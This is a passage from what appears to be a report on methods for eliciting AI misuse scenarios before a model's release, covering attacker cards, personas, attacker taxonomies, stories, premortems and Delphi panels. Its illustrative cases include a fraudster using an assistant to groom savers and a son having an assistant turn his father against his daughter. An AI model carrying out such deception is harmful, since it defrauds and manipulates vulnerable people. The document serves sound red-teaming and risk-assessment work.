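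Uplift also depends on the attacker. Zhang (2026) warns in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that two developers can appear to measure the same risk while assuming different attackers.

A group can specify the attacker roughly with a deck of cards, or more exactly by describing one imaginary person or rating the attacker on fixed scales.

### Prompts on cards

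Security Cards is a deck from the University of Washington. It has 42 cards, grouped into four dimensions, according to *Threat Modeling: A Summary of Available Methods* (Shevchenko, Chick and colleagues, 2018).

| Dimension | Cards | Some of the topics |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary's motivations | 13 | Money; politics; malice or revenge; curiosity or boredom |
| Adversary's resources | 11 | Expertise; time; inside knowledge; a future world |
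| Adversary's methods | 9 | Manipulation or coercion; indirect attack; attack cover-up |
| Human impact | 9 | Financial well-being; relationships; the biosphere |

The front of each card has a topic and a photograph, and the back has questions and examples. In Mead's instructions, the organisers invite the system's users or buyers, its engineers and some security experts. Everyone reads at least one card from each dimension. The group then takes one dimension at a time, sorts the cards by how relevant and risky each topic is for the system, and discusses the order. At this stage, the group keeps ideas that seem unlikely or illogical. Someone records what an attack could affect and who might attack, why and how.

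For the hypothetical assistant, the human-impact cards could bring in the savers who were missing from the STRIDE diagram, because participants who discuss "financial well-being" have to ask whose well-being they mean. But the deck has no clear stopping point. There are 11,583 ways to take one card from each dimension, so participants will follow the combinations that interest them. Shevchenko and colleagues class the cards as a brainstorming technique rather than a formal method, and say that industry rarely uses them. The attacker that participants describe may also be no more specific than "someone who wants money and has time".

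### One unwanted user

Researchers at DePaul University developed persona non grata from a technique in product design, where a persona is a detailed description of an imaginary user. According to Atzeni and colleagues, designers wanted personas because programmers who design for "the user" tend to reimagine that user to fit whatever they have built, which is harder to do with a specific person. Participants who write about "criminals" can just as easily give them a programmer's skills in one step of a scenario and a salesman's charm in the next.

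Mead divides the work into four steps:

1. Motivation: why the person would misuse the system, for example for money, revenge or recognition.
2. Goals: what the person wants to do, and how they plan to get away with it.
3. Skills: what abilities, equipment and contacts they have.
4. Misuse cases: what they could do with those skills to reach those goals.

Mead's example is "Mike", a contractor who installed radio-controlled sewage equipment for a local authority. The authority later turned him down for a job, and he wants revenge on it and his former employer. He plans to release sewage into parks and rivers and make the releases look like malfunctions, so that the public blames the people he resents. The disguise follows from his motive, whereas someone who wanted a ransom would need the authority to know the attack was deliberate.

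An invented attacker persona for the hypothetical assistant might be Dana, a 44-year-old who sold high-risk investments by telephone for nine years, until a regulator closed the firm. She has debts and believes her bosses kept money she earned. She wants to make $300,000 in a year without meeting a victim or hiring anyone who might talk. She knows what nervous savers ask and how to reassure them, and she kept a list of 600 old customers. She can't program and uses the assistant through its ordinary app. A cousin handles the payments, and together they have $20,000 to spend.

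Two scenarios follow from her aims and skills:

| Part | New savers | Old customers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Dana and her cousin | Dana and her cousin |
| Aim | $300,000 within a year | Quick money from people she knows how to reach |
| AI capability used | Long persuasive conversation | Memory of what each customer lost; conversation |
| Steps | Let the assistant talk to savers for weeks, then take over when someone is ready to invest | Write under another name and charge a fee to recover the money lost through the closed firm |
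| Target | Savers she has never met | The 600 people on her list |
| Harm | Lost savings in several hundred households | A second loss for people who have already lost once |

The first scenario is the familiar investment fraud, except that Dana is good at closing a sale and needs the assistant only for the weeks before it. The model could fail a test that required it to complete the whole fraud alone and still be very useful to her.

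The second scenario comes from the customer list, which would not appear on any diagram of the assistant. The harm is also far too small for Meta's list of catastrophic outcomes. However, Dana could write to 600 people with little help, so the uplift from the assistant is probably small. A developer could reasonably leave this scenario to its ordinary abuse policies.

A single persona like Dana leads a group only to the misuses that suit that persona, so the group needs several. Even then, it may miss a lot. Mead reports that teams using the technique in a comparative experiment consistently found only a subset of threat types.

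### Rating the attacker on scales

Even with this much detail, one tester might assume that Dana could download a model and run it herself, while another might limit her to the app. Attribute profiles are meant to settle such disagreements by giving the attacker a rating for each assumption.

The idea is older than frontier AI. In *Threat Actor Type Inference and Characterization within Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2021), Mavroeidis, Casey and colleagues build on Casey's 2007 Threat Agent Library, which defines 21 types of attacker by eight attributes, including skills, resources and motivation. They argue that type labels are unreliable without such definitions, since people understand even "hacktivist" differently. They also note that STIX, a standard format for sharing cyber threat information, would allow an entry for a "nation-state" attacker with the resources of one individual.

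Zhang describes an attacker by six attributes, which have 29 tiers in total, rather than by type. The taxonomy covers cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Attribute | What it covers | Tiers, from lowest to highest | Main sources for the tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Ability to use or modify an AI model | Basic (prompts through existing interfaces); intermediate (runs own models); advanced (builds systems around models); expert (alters model weights); pioneer (achieves what the field thought impossible) | The STIX scale of attacker sophistication |
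| Prior domain knowledge | Expertise in the harmful field, without AI | Uninformed; aware; educated; skilled; authoritative | Research on how people acquire skills and on the practical knowledge that weapons programmes need |
| Organisational capacity | Structure of the group | Siloed (1–4 people); group (4–12); specialised (12–30); structured (30–100); institutional (100 or more) | A study of 254 cases of terrorist organisation; a typology of lone attackers |
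| Operational infrastructure | Physical and digital assets already available | General (public resources); privileged (restricted resources); dedicated (own purpose-built facilities); extensive (large-scale facilities) | A cybersecurity model that separates infrastructure attackers own from infrastructure they only use |
| Financial capacity | Money available | Minimal (under $1,000); low (to $50,000); moderate (to $1 million); high (to $10 million); substantial (above that) | Costs of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe and of some larger attacks |
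| Time horizon | Time spent, including preparation | Impulsive (under a day); expedient (to a week); deliberate (to a month); sustained (to six months); enduring (longer) | Planning times in 272 American terrorism cases; time that hackers spent in networks before detection |

The higher financial tiers depend on a few cases because nearly all of the 40 plots cost less than $50,000, and Zhang calls the top tier preliminary. The time tiers combine the weeks or months that terrorists spent planning with the days that hackers spent inside a network, and Zhang treats both measures as rough proxies.

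If the taxonomy is stretched to cover fraud, Dana rates as basic, skilled, siloed, privileged (because of the customer list), low and enduring. Testers would know to use the ordinary app and allow for months of conversation. But no attribute covers the attacker's goal, since Zhang built the taxonomy around capacities. Someone with identical ratings might instead want to blackmail a former employer. The scales also allow 12,500 profiles, so a group still needs cards, personas or something similar to decide which attackers to rate and what those attackers want.

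Zhang wants developers to settle their attacker profiles before testing, just as researchers running medical or economic trials commit in advance to how they will analyse the data. This prevents researchers from picking a method afterwards because it gives a convenient answer. A developer with a worrying test result could similarly be tempted to decide that real attackers would have less time or money than the testers did. Under Zhang's proposal, developers would publish the profiles in their safety frameworks and explain with each new model how the tests matched them. An outside body would check this and keep a public register. Developers who are unsure about an attacker could give a range of tiers.

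This is a proposal from a master's capstone submitted at Tsinghua University in June 2026. Zhang assessed the taxonomy against published criteria for taxonomies but reports no trial with developers, so nobody knows whether two groups would give the same attacker the same ratings. One of Zhang's examples suggests they might not. Zhang rates a radicalised graduate researcher as intermediate in technical sophistication, the tier for people who run their own models, but describes this person as having minimal experience beyond consumer interfaces, which fits the basic tier.

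### Attackers nobody in the room has met

A persona such as Dana can be rated precisely and still be unrealistic. Developer staff may know a great deal about models without ever having spoken to a fraudster, and their personas could come mostly from films and news stories. Atzeni and colleagues themselves warn that designers who picture a "super-hacker" may build defences that are far too cautious for the risks the system faces. Mead notes that personas of ordinary users normally come from interviews and surveys, whereas personae non gratae come from techniques such as brainstorming. *Identifying Implicit Vulnerabilities through Personas as Goal Models* (Faily, Iacob and colleagues, 2020) likewise describes personae non gratae as built on assumptions about attackers.

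Attacker personas can be based on better material, such as real criminal cases. Mead based Mike on Vitek Boden, who was convicted of causing sewage releases in Queensland in 2000. Atzeni and colleagues turned this approach into a procedure while working on webinos, a European project to run web applications across phones, computers, televisions and cars. They collected judgments, pleas and sentences, along with published descriptions of attacker types and anecdotes from security experts. For each persona, they extracted 20 to 50 short facts from this material, wrote them on sticky notes and grouped them into traits.

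The team also had to support each trait with an argument. For "Irwin", a software developer who steals intellectual property, they recorded the facts that supported each claim and showed how confident they were in it with words such as "presumably". Their format also has a place for rebuttals, so a colleague who doubts that Irwin ignores contracts can look up the grounds for that claim and challenge them. Faily and colleagues, who use a similar structure, accept that claims about what a persona wants can never be certain, but they think the structure provides some assurance.

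The team tried its six personas in a two-day workshop with app developers, security specialists and usability experts. As participants built attack trees, they used the personas to suggest which steps an attacker might or might not take. For a step that involved tricking someone into installing an application, for example, they discussed how Irwin could exploit his colleagues' trust. Atzeni and colleagues report that the personas made the attacks more believable to people outside security. They did not compare the results with those from a group using invented personas, so the workshop shows that the method is usable but not that it produces better scenarios.

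Case records also have gaps. Atzeni and colleagues thought professional hackers working for governments or organised crime could be very dangerous, but left them out because accurate information was not generally available. These are among the attackers a frontier developer most needs to understand. Court records also over-represent attackers who were easy to catch. In an unreviewed preprint, *Enhancing the Construction of Attacker Personas in Cybersecurity Software Designs*, Ilesanmi, Faily and colleagues (2024) use the case of Gary McKinnon, who got into 97 American government computers. Investigators traced him fairly easily, and he said a professional would not have used their own or a partner's email address to download the software.

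The same preprint shows how records can create a new stereotype. Ilesanmi and colleagues examine three cases and suggest, based partly on two defendants, that Asperger syndrome may be a common trait of cybercriminals. They add that not everyone with the condition is likely to offend. But the courts discussed both men's health because they were fighting extradition, and two such cases provide almost no evidence about attackers in general.

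A developer could still improve Dana by reading court judgments in fraud cases. These might show how many victims a pair of fraudsters can handle and whether they go back to old customers, but they could not show what Dana would do with next year's assistant.

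## Starting from stories and open discussion

Staff have to invent part of a misuse scenario, and in story methods they do this openly. Participants read or write a short story about the system, or talk freely about how people might misuse it, and then turn their ideas into scenarios.

The main argument for starting with stories and open discussion is that the other methods limit the answers in advance. STRIDE has six types of threat, Meta's workshops focus on catastrophes, and Zhang's attackers have six attributes. Each method helps participants find misuse that fits an existing category. *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (2020) makes a related argument about AI harms in general, that people struggle to foresee harms they have not seen before, even ones that look obvious afterwards. It calls these lapses "failures of imagination", a term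 borrowed from Arthur C. Clarke, and recommends considering a wide range of people, uses and outputs instead of relying on a familiar checklist.

Suppose an engineer writes a story about the hypothetical assistant. She needs a main character and picks a widower of 81. He couldn't set up the assistant himself, so his son did it and controls the account. All winter the assistant reads the old man his post and reminds him to take his pills. On the son's instructions, it also tells him that his daughter is after his money, and by spring he has changed his will. The engineer came to write about inheritance without planning to, because she had to decide who set up the account and then give that person a motive.

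The earlier methods would not easily have led her to the son. He is the account's legitimate user, so none of STRIDE's questions point to him. One changed will is far too small a harm for Meta's list. A group naming attackers will probably think of criminals before relatives. The Security Cards on coercion and relationships come closest.

Some evidence suggests that developers' ordinary risk lists include too little misuse. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares the risks developers mention in model cards (documents that describe a model's uses and limits) with the harms in a database of AI incidents. Malicious use accounts for over 22% of the recorded harms but only 4% of the risks in the model cards. However, model cards are not written in elicitation sessions, and the comparison does not test whether a story would have helped developers identify more misuse.

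### Six engineers at IBM

Houde, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Business (mis)Use Cases of Generative AI*, used stories in interviews with six software engineers who had AI experience, all from their own organisation, IBM Research. The researchers wrote three "design fictions", short invented stories about a future technology. Each story had one part set in 2020 and another in 2030.

| Medium | 2020 | 2030 |
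|---|---|---|
| Text | A website offers to rewrite other people's books so that nobody can recognise the source | Rewritten books flood Amazon, and the original authors cannot prove theft in court |
| Video | An insurer refuses to pay for a woman's lung treatment because a fake wedding video shows her smoking | Insurers routinely reject claims with fake video, although the law forbids it |
| Audio | A missing background hum casts doubt on a recording in a murder trial | Software can produce convincing background noise, which throws past convictions into doubt |

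The researchers first explained generative AI and how people might use it maliciously. The engineer then read the 2020 part of a story and invented a worst-case misuse for 2030. The researchers showed their own 2030 version only afterward, so it could not influence the engineer's scenario.

With both versions in mind, the engineer answered seven questions: whether the scenario was plausible, whether it was serious, how it could be worse, how it could be better, what could prevent it, whether there was a way out, and who should improve matters. Each of the three stories took about 15 minutes, and the researchers varied their order.

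The engineers expected fakes to become cheap and common, and several of their ideas were about the consequences. For example, people might record verified videos of themselves for protection, and bookshops might put a "written by humans" section at the back. Houde and colleagues acknowledge that the comments "stayed at a quite general level". Few of those they report name an attacker or describe any steps, so a developer could not test a model against most of them.

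The question about making things worse led to one of the more specific ideas, an engineer's suggestion that models posing as people in live conversation could be particularly harmful. Houde and colleagues compare this with existing scams where someone pretends to be a distant relative who needs money abroad. This is fairly close to the investment fraud in the running example, and it suggests that a follow-up question can be as productive as the story.

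The engineers disagreed about how plausible such futures were. Some thought they were inevitable because fakes would be cheap and people are often malevolent. Others expected law, markets and detection tools to prevent them, and pointed out that societies have generally managed to authenticate things they care about, such as money and passports. When engineers judged a scenario implausible, they also judged it not serious. A developer could therefore drop a grave misuse from its list merely because someone doubts it will happen. To avoid this, facilitators could ask separately how likely a misuse is and how bad the harm would be if it occurred.

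The engineers' answers also depended on who had written the story. They suggested that machine-written text might be better than human writing for some purposes when they discussed the futures they had written themselves, but worried about a descent into mediocrity when they discussed the researchers' versions.

With only six people, that contrast could easily be due to chance. The study also had no comparison group that used a checklist or answered a plain question about misuse, and the researchers did not count the scenarios or judge whether any were new. The study therefore cannot show that stories find more misuse, or different misuse, than other methods. The most surprising attacker in the study, an established insurance company, came from the researchers' story and not from an engineer. Houde and colleagues call for more diverse informants.

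### An open workshop in Oxford

Participants can also begin with open discussion. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) describes a workshop held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. The first morning consisted of talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, with an emphasis on underexplored risks. In the afternoon, participants split into groups to discuss areas of security and possible scenarios, then split up again to discuss defences. A smaller group met the next day and voted on which defences seemed useful and tractable.

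Discussing scenarios before defences is sensible, since people already thinking about solutions may leave out misuses they cannot prevent. The talks also gave specialists from different fields some shared knowledge. A developer could copy this timetable, but its staff would be very different from the original participants. Only seven of the 36 participants listed in the report gave an affiliation with OpenAI, DeepMind, Google or Microsoft Research. Most of the others came from universities and research institutes.

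Brundage and colleagues wrote the report from notes of the discussions and from their own research before and after the workshop, then sent a draft to all attendees and some other specialists. Readers can compare the published scenarios with later events, but they cannot tell which of them came from the afternoon groups. The workshop followed the Chatham House rule, under which people may repeat what others said but not reveal who said it.

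Some of the participants' concerns did not become scenarios. Some attendees considered the concentration of power to be the biggest threat from AI, including the possibility that organisations controlling AI services would misuse them. Brundage and colleagues mention this in an appendix but set it aside because they had limited the report to direct malicious use. Developer staff might find it even harder to pursue such a scenario, since the attacker would be their own employer.

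### Imagining that the harm has already happened

A premortem is a more structured kind of discussion, in which a team assumes that its project has failed and explains why. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, sets out the steps:

1. The team hears the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of, especially reasons they would normally be too tactful to mention.
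4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and the group continues until it has recorded them all.
5. The project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

Klein argues that this makes it safer to speak up. In one of his examples, a team member had sat silently through a long meeting about software for planning air campaigns. During the premortem, he pointed out that it would run far too slowly on some of the laptops in the field. The developers turned out to have a shortcut they had been reluctant to mention. An engineer with doubts about the hypothetical assistant might keep quiet at a launch meeting but speak up when the leader asks everyone for reasons.

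The leader's announcement determines how much participants have to invent. If the leader says that thousands of households have lost their savings, participants have to explain a harm they didn't choose, and the exercise becomes a version of working back from an outcome. If the leader says only that the company withdrew the assistant after people misused it, participants also have to come up with the harm.

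*Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021) recommends premortems to foresee the worst uses of AI and compares them with the war games of American defence and intelligence agencies. It offers no evidence that premortems work for this purpose. The evidence from other fields is more limited than it often appears. Klein cites a single experiment, which Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989. He writes that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%.

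*The premortem*, an online review of the research, corrects this account. Participants who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than those who imagined that it might happen. Mitchell and her colleagues did not assess the quality of the reasons. A group that would normally list ten ways to misuse the assistant might therefore list thirteen, but the experiment does not show whether the extra three would be realistic. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a later health study, misreports the same result more seriously, as a 30% improvement in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes.

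Some later experiments measured confidence instead. *The premortem* reports that Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) tested 53 students using a plan for responding to a possible security breach at their university. Students who imagined failure lost more confidence than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. Keysor and colleagues conclude that the procedure led to "better idea generation", but the results they report are ratings of confidence and understanding, and a group can lose confidence in a product launch without thinking of any new misuses.

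A 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, described in *The premortem*, is much closer to what a developer needs. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either premortems or ordinary brainstorming. Every team then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. Senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They also did better at finding the unexpected problems that had occurred in the real project behind the exercise.

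This is fairly good evidence that a premortem can improve the quality of a list, and the participants resembled developer staff in some ways. But AI misuse differs from the failure of a torpedo fuse because an attacker might look for the weakness that the engineers forgot.

Premortems also produce long lists in working teams. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) studied ten teams with 68 members and found that the teams listed an average of 17.8 different reasons for failure. Most concerned the execution of the design, communication within the team and the complexity of the game. Few teams simplified their designs afterwards, even though most had identified solutions. In a premortem on the hypothetical assistant, staff could likewise list mainly missed deadlines and poor teamwork unless the leader specifies that somebody misused it.

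EFCOG, an association of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems from the Savannah River Site, a nuclear facility, and judged the method favourably. However, its team chose to study the method because it already had a good reputation there.

### Writing before talking

Research on brainstorming supports Klein's instruction to write alone first. Studies usually compare a group that talks with the same number of people working separately, then pool the separate lists and count each repeated idea once. Keysor and colleagues cite a 1991 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier experiments) by Mullen, Johnson and Salas, which found that groups produced fewer unique ideas than people brainstorming individually.

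This is probably because only one person can speak at a time, and the others may forget an idea or decide it isn't worth mentioning. The first speaker can also set the subject. If the head of product opens with investment fraud, the group may spend the next twenty minutes on fraud, and the engineer with the story about the widower may never tell it.

The finding concerns the number of ideas, but participants may still need discussion to combine them. The investment fraud, for example, uses the assistant's conversation, memory and account access together. One participant may know how fraudsters win trust, while another knows how long the assistant keeps its notes. Writing ideas down before the discussion preserves both contributions until the group can connect them.

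In a second experiment with 43 students, Keysor and colleagues found no significant difference in confidence between people who did a premortem alone and those who did it in a group. They take this as a sign that working in groups did no harm. But the sample was small, and the result concerns confidence rather than the number of ideas people produced, so it does not contradict the brainstorming research.

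Brainwriting goes further by having participants exchange their ideas in writing. The tobacco study combined it with a premortem. Participants heard about a new procedure for helping patients stop smoking, imagined that it had failed at their own clinic, and wrote down why. They then looked for solutions.

The same order works for stories. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) describes workshops on trust and safety, the work of protecting people from harm online. Participants received a large card with a prompt and spent about 15 minutes writing a story set two years ahead. Halfway through, the researchers checked whether anyone needed help. Participants then read their stories aloud and discussed them for about 45 minutes. The prompt was for optimistic stories about AI reducing harm, so the workshops do not show how well the format elicits misuse scenarios. A developer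 could keep the timetable and ask for a story in which someone misuses the assistant.

### Whether stories widen the list

Other recent studies have given stories to AI practitioners or used stories in exercises about AI. These studies mostly concern unfairness and accidental harm, so they offer only indirect evidence about misuse.

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) tested "sticky" stories, written to be memorable, on practitioners who were not already enthusiastic about responsible AI. Participants thought critically about the sticky stories but only skimmed the plainer ones. At least ten of those who recorded harms mostly repeated categories they had noted before, including one who said "oh, wow" during the study. A story can evidently surprise people without adding much to their list of harms, and its vivid details may also make the events it describes seem likelier than they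 are.

It is also hard to measure whether a list has become broader. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) reports a study in which 45 people filled in a model card for an imagined system under one of three conditions. One group first read stories about benefits and harms, and another could discuss such stories with simulated experts. Two researchers then sorted the harms into types, but their agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). If trained researchers often disagree about a harm's type, a claim that stories produce more types needs some caution.

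Real incidents can also serve as stories. *RiskLens* (2026) describes several tools that use them, including BLIP, which extracts the undesirable consequences of technology from online articles, and Farsight, which finds incident reports related to the product a developer is building. *Farsight* (2024) reports a test in which participants listed the possible harms of an email summariser, used a harm-finding tool on a different product, and then listed the harms of an article summariser without help. Those who had used Farsight or a simpler version of it found more harms afterwards, but the average likelihood and severity of the harms did not change. Many participants said they had moved from thinking about the product in general to thinking about specific uses and people. Most of the IBM engineers' comments lacked this kind of detail.

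## Who should supply the scenarios: staff, outside specialists or language models

The six engineers at IBM may have kept their comments general because they knew too little about fraud or blackmail to be more specific. If so, a developer would need participants who know more about such crimes.

### What staff know and what they may leave out

Staff can discuss a product before outsiders know it exists. Suppose the next version of the hypothetical assistant will make phone calls. The engineers building that feature can imagine fraudsters using it to call savers while the company is still deciding how many calls to allow. An outside fraud specialist would have to sign a confidentiality agreement or wait for the release. Staff can act on a scenario directly, since the people who write it may also set the limit on calls.

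Goldstein and Sastry make a similar case for using staff as red-teamers. Frontier companies often have the most advanced techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, so their employees may be among the most effective testers. But they also warn, in an article Sastry co-wrote while at OpenAI, that employees may lack expertise in some kinds of threat, fall into groupthink or have too little time. Employees who believe the company wants to ship its product may also have an incentive to play down risks or avoid testing for new misuses.

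Goldstein and Sastry present these weaknesses as possibilities and don't measure them. They are also writing about testing, and two of the weaknesses are probably worse when staff write scenarios. A tester who knows nothing about fraud can at least look up the misuse they were told to test, but a scenario writer has to think of it first. The incentive problem is harder to detect. If a tester plays down a bad result, a colleague can run the test again, but if an employee thinks of an awkward misuse and keeps quiet, there is nothing to check.

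### How practitioners picture attackers

Two interview studies give some idea of how much machine-learning practitioners know about attackers. Both concern attacks on a model, such as altering an input to make the model give the wrong answer, so they are only indirect evidence about misuse.

For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2021), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues interviewed 15 practitioners at European start-ups. Participants drew the system they worked on and discussed where someone could attack it. Seven doubted that real attackers would have the motive or the ability. One, who worked in medicine, said, "I'm not sure what the benefit is for whoever is trying to do that." Four thought the problem was someone else's responsibility, such as a client's or another team's. But a participant who worked in cybersecurity had already seen plenty of cases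 of ordinary criminals exploiting gaps in AI systems to commit partly automated fraud.

Practitioners can also misjudge what an attack requires. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through the freelancing site Upwork. Nearly half had not heard of this type of attack. One, whose company let customers send inputs to its models over the internet, believed that an attacker would first have to break into the company's internal systems. In fact, an attacker can work out misleading inputs by sending queries as a customer.

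Interviewees made similar mistakes even after the interviewers had defined the attacks and given examples, and only a detailed discussion corrected them. A five-minute briefing on fraud at the start of an elicitation session might therefore leave participants with a wrong idea of what fraudsters need.

The interviews also support Goldstein and Sastry's concern about time. One participant interviewed by Mink and colleagues described projects so short that there was "no time nor energy" for security defences. Others did not know who was responsible for protecting a model, or assumed that the security team would do it.

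A participant who worked for a defence intelligence agency had a very different view. He said that his team saw attacks on models "all the time", although the subject "sounds like a boogeyman to a lot of engineers". He and the cybersecurity specialist are only two people, but experience with real attackers plausibly helps people come up with scenarios. A developer choosing ten employees for a session should probably include several from the team that investigates abuse, even if they know less about how the model works.

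These practitioners differ from the staff of a frontier developer in important ways. All of Bieringer and colleagues' participants worked at companies with fewer than 200 employees, and many of Mink and colleagues' built models for tasks such as forecasting sales. Frontier companies have specialised teams for testing dangerous uses, which presumably know more about attackers, but outsiders can't easily find out how much more. Bieringer and colleagues approached two large multinational companies, and both refused to take part after internal risk assessments.

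### How companies run the sessions

More is known about threat modelling at large companies outside the AI industry. Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues interviewed 13 security specialists for *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (2024). The specialists came from seven organisations, each with thousands of employees, in sectors such as energy, finance and transport.

The system's developers usually attend, along with the product owner (who decides what the team works on) and an architect. Someone from the security team facilitates. Managers rarely take part and mostly hear about the results afterwards. Incident responders, who deal with attacks as they happen, rarely have time to attend, but two interviewees thought they would be particularly useful because they know which weaknesses attackers actually exploit.

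A session often begins with an introduction to the method, which can be two or three slides or last 45 minutes. The group then draws the system or corrects an old diagram, and uses a fairly loose version of STRIDE to look for threats. It usually stops when nobody can think of new threats or when it has discussed every part of the system. The results go into a report or, to save time, a presentation.

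Several of the difficulties would probably affect an AI developer too:

- Participants lose interest when a session runs too long, gets too technical or lets one or two people dominate.
- Teams that study a worked example tend to find the same threats again and miss others.
- Many participants never discuss who the attacker is.
- Teams that have seen the method once can do most of the work, but still miss some threats that a security expert would notice.

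Interviewees thought that staff had to learn "worst-case thinking", and examples are an obvious way to teach it. But if a facilitator uses investment fraud as the example, staff may mostly suggest other versions of investment fraud. It would be safer to use an example from another product, or to hold examples back until everyone has written down some ideas.

Staff do not always act on the threats they identify, which weakens the argument that they have the power to act. The team that built the system usually decides what to do about the threats, and follow-up depends on its other priorities. One interviewee's product owner did not find the results "exciting enough right now". Sometimes a team assumes that another team will deal with the problem, or the session takes place too late to change the design. The engineers who could limit the assistant's phone calls might be unable to do so if the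 scenario reached them a week before launch.

Making the sessions compulsory might not help. Most of the organisations preferred to persuade teams, and one interviewee predicted that under compliance requirements people would "just not write stuff down anymore". This concerns developers that have signed the EU's Code of Practice, because the regulator sees their reports. An employee who expects an official to read the list may be less willing to add a misuse that the company cannot yet prevent.

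Verreydt and colleagues interviewed only people with security roles. Developers who attended the sessions might have given a different account, especially of who talked most.

### Reducing the influence of rank

A Delphi study is one way to stop senior or talkative people from dominating. It lets a group exchange reasons without a face-to-face discussion:

1. Each person answers the questions separately and explains the answers.
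2. The organisers share the group's answers and reasons without names.
3. Each person answers again, and can keep or change the original answers.
4. The organisers repeat the exchange for a set number of rounds.

Suppose the head of product thinks the scenario about the widower and his son is trivial, while the engineer who wrote it thinks it is serious. Junior staff may side with the head of product in a meeting, but in a Delphi study they read two unsigned explanations and have to decide which is more convincing. Exchanging explanations can also resolve disagreements caused by misunderstanding. If the head of product thought "serious" meant thousands of victims and the engineer meant one ruined life, their explanations should make that clear.

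Anonymity would protect people less in a small company, where colleagues may recognise who made an argument even without a name attached. Three rounds of anonymous answers also cannot supply knowledge that no one on the panel has, such as how fraudsters take payments.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the procedure on a much larger scale. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts from around the world estimated how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause different levels of harm within five years, first if organisations carried on as usual and then if they adopted pragmatic protections. The top level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

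On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm under business as usual. With protections in place, five remained above 10%, including AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as summaries of what the experts believe, and warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below 10%. The headline results pool the whole panel, so they don't show whether experts employed by AI companies were less worried than the others. That comparison would help test Goldstein and Sastry's suspicion that employees understate risks.

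The main limitation for scenario elicitation is that the experts rated a fixed list. The 24 categories come from an earlier review that sorted the risks in 74 existing frameworks. One category combines cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, which is too broad to help a tester decide which attacker to consider or what to try. The categories also overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count as either a weapons risk or a "dangerous capability".

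A fixed form can also distort the answers. One of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems, but the harm scale did not cover harm to them. The organisers told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights. Several experts said afterwards that their ratings reflected confusion about the question more than their view of the risk.

A developer could adapt the procedure by adding an opening round in which staff submit their own misuse scenarios anonymously. The organisers would merge duplicates, and participants would rate the remaining scenarios in later rounds. The study of 272 experts did not include such a round, so it offers no evidence on whether an anonymous first round would produce more scenarios than a workshop. The extra round would probably lengthen the process.

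### Bringing in outside specialists

Goldstein and Sastry expect external testers to offer a wider range of expertise than staff and to be less influenced by company policy. External testers can also warn the public if a company releases a model too early, although a confidentiality agreement may discourage them. Goldstein and Sastry also suggest that a company might use outside testing mainly to reassure regulators.

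An outsider may also notice habits that staff take for granted. *Threat modeling in Dutch organizations* (Sion, Verreydt and Yskout, 2023), a fuller report on the same interviews, describes an organisation that hired an expert to introduce threat modelling. An employee shadowed the expert for three months and valued that the expert lacked "the bias of the organization and its processes". The expert helped establish the practice, but the organisation still ran its own sessions.

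Confidentiality hinders outside specialists less in writing scenarios than in testing a model. A former fraud investigator who knows nothing about the assistant could explain how criminals win trust, at what point most victims drop out and what help criminals would pay for. Staff could then compare this account with unreleased features. But staff would still have to connect the feature to the crime themselves, and they could choose to leave that connection out.

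A developer also has to choose which outside specialists to hire, and if it has never thought about fraud, it is unlikely to hire a fraud specialist. Goldstein and Sastry suggest a partial solution for red-teaming, modelled on the "bug bounties" that software companies pay to people who report security flaws. A developer could similarly pay anyone who submits a serious misuse scenario missing from its list. It would have to judge which submissions were realistic and keep the most dangerous ones private.

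They also propose an independent body to oversee testing, which could be a government institute or an industry group such as the Frontier Model Forum. A specialist who works for three developers may go through three background checks, and a shared body could replace these with one. It could also set rules for handling dangerous information. If the body collected scenarios as well, a developer could learn of a misuse it had missed from a specialist working for another developer. Developers would have to either trust the body with their product plans or accept scenarios written without knowledge of those plans.

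### Asking the people who would be harmed

Researchers in human-centred threat modelling study threats to people in a particular setting, such as harassment of journalists or surveillance of migrants. They treat the people who face these threats as the experts on their own risks. A retired saver, for example, may have received hundreds of fraudulent calls without being a specialist in fraud.

For *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice*, Usman, Zou and Zappala (2025) interviewed 23 researchers who do this kind of threat modeling. One said that researchers sometimes identify threats on behalf of users and forget that the users may consider other threats more important. Another thought that researchers already knew which risks existed for most groups, but still needed to learn which were most common and most damaging. Learning this could help a developer that has a long list of scenarios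 but no sense of what each would mean to a victim.

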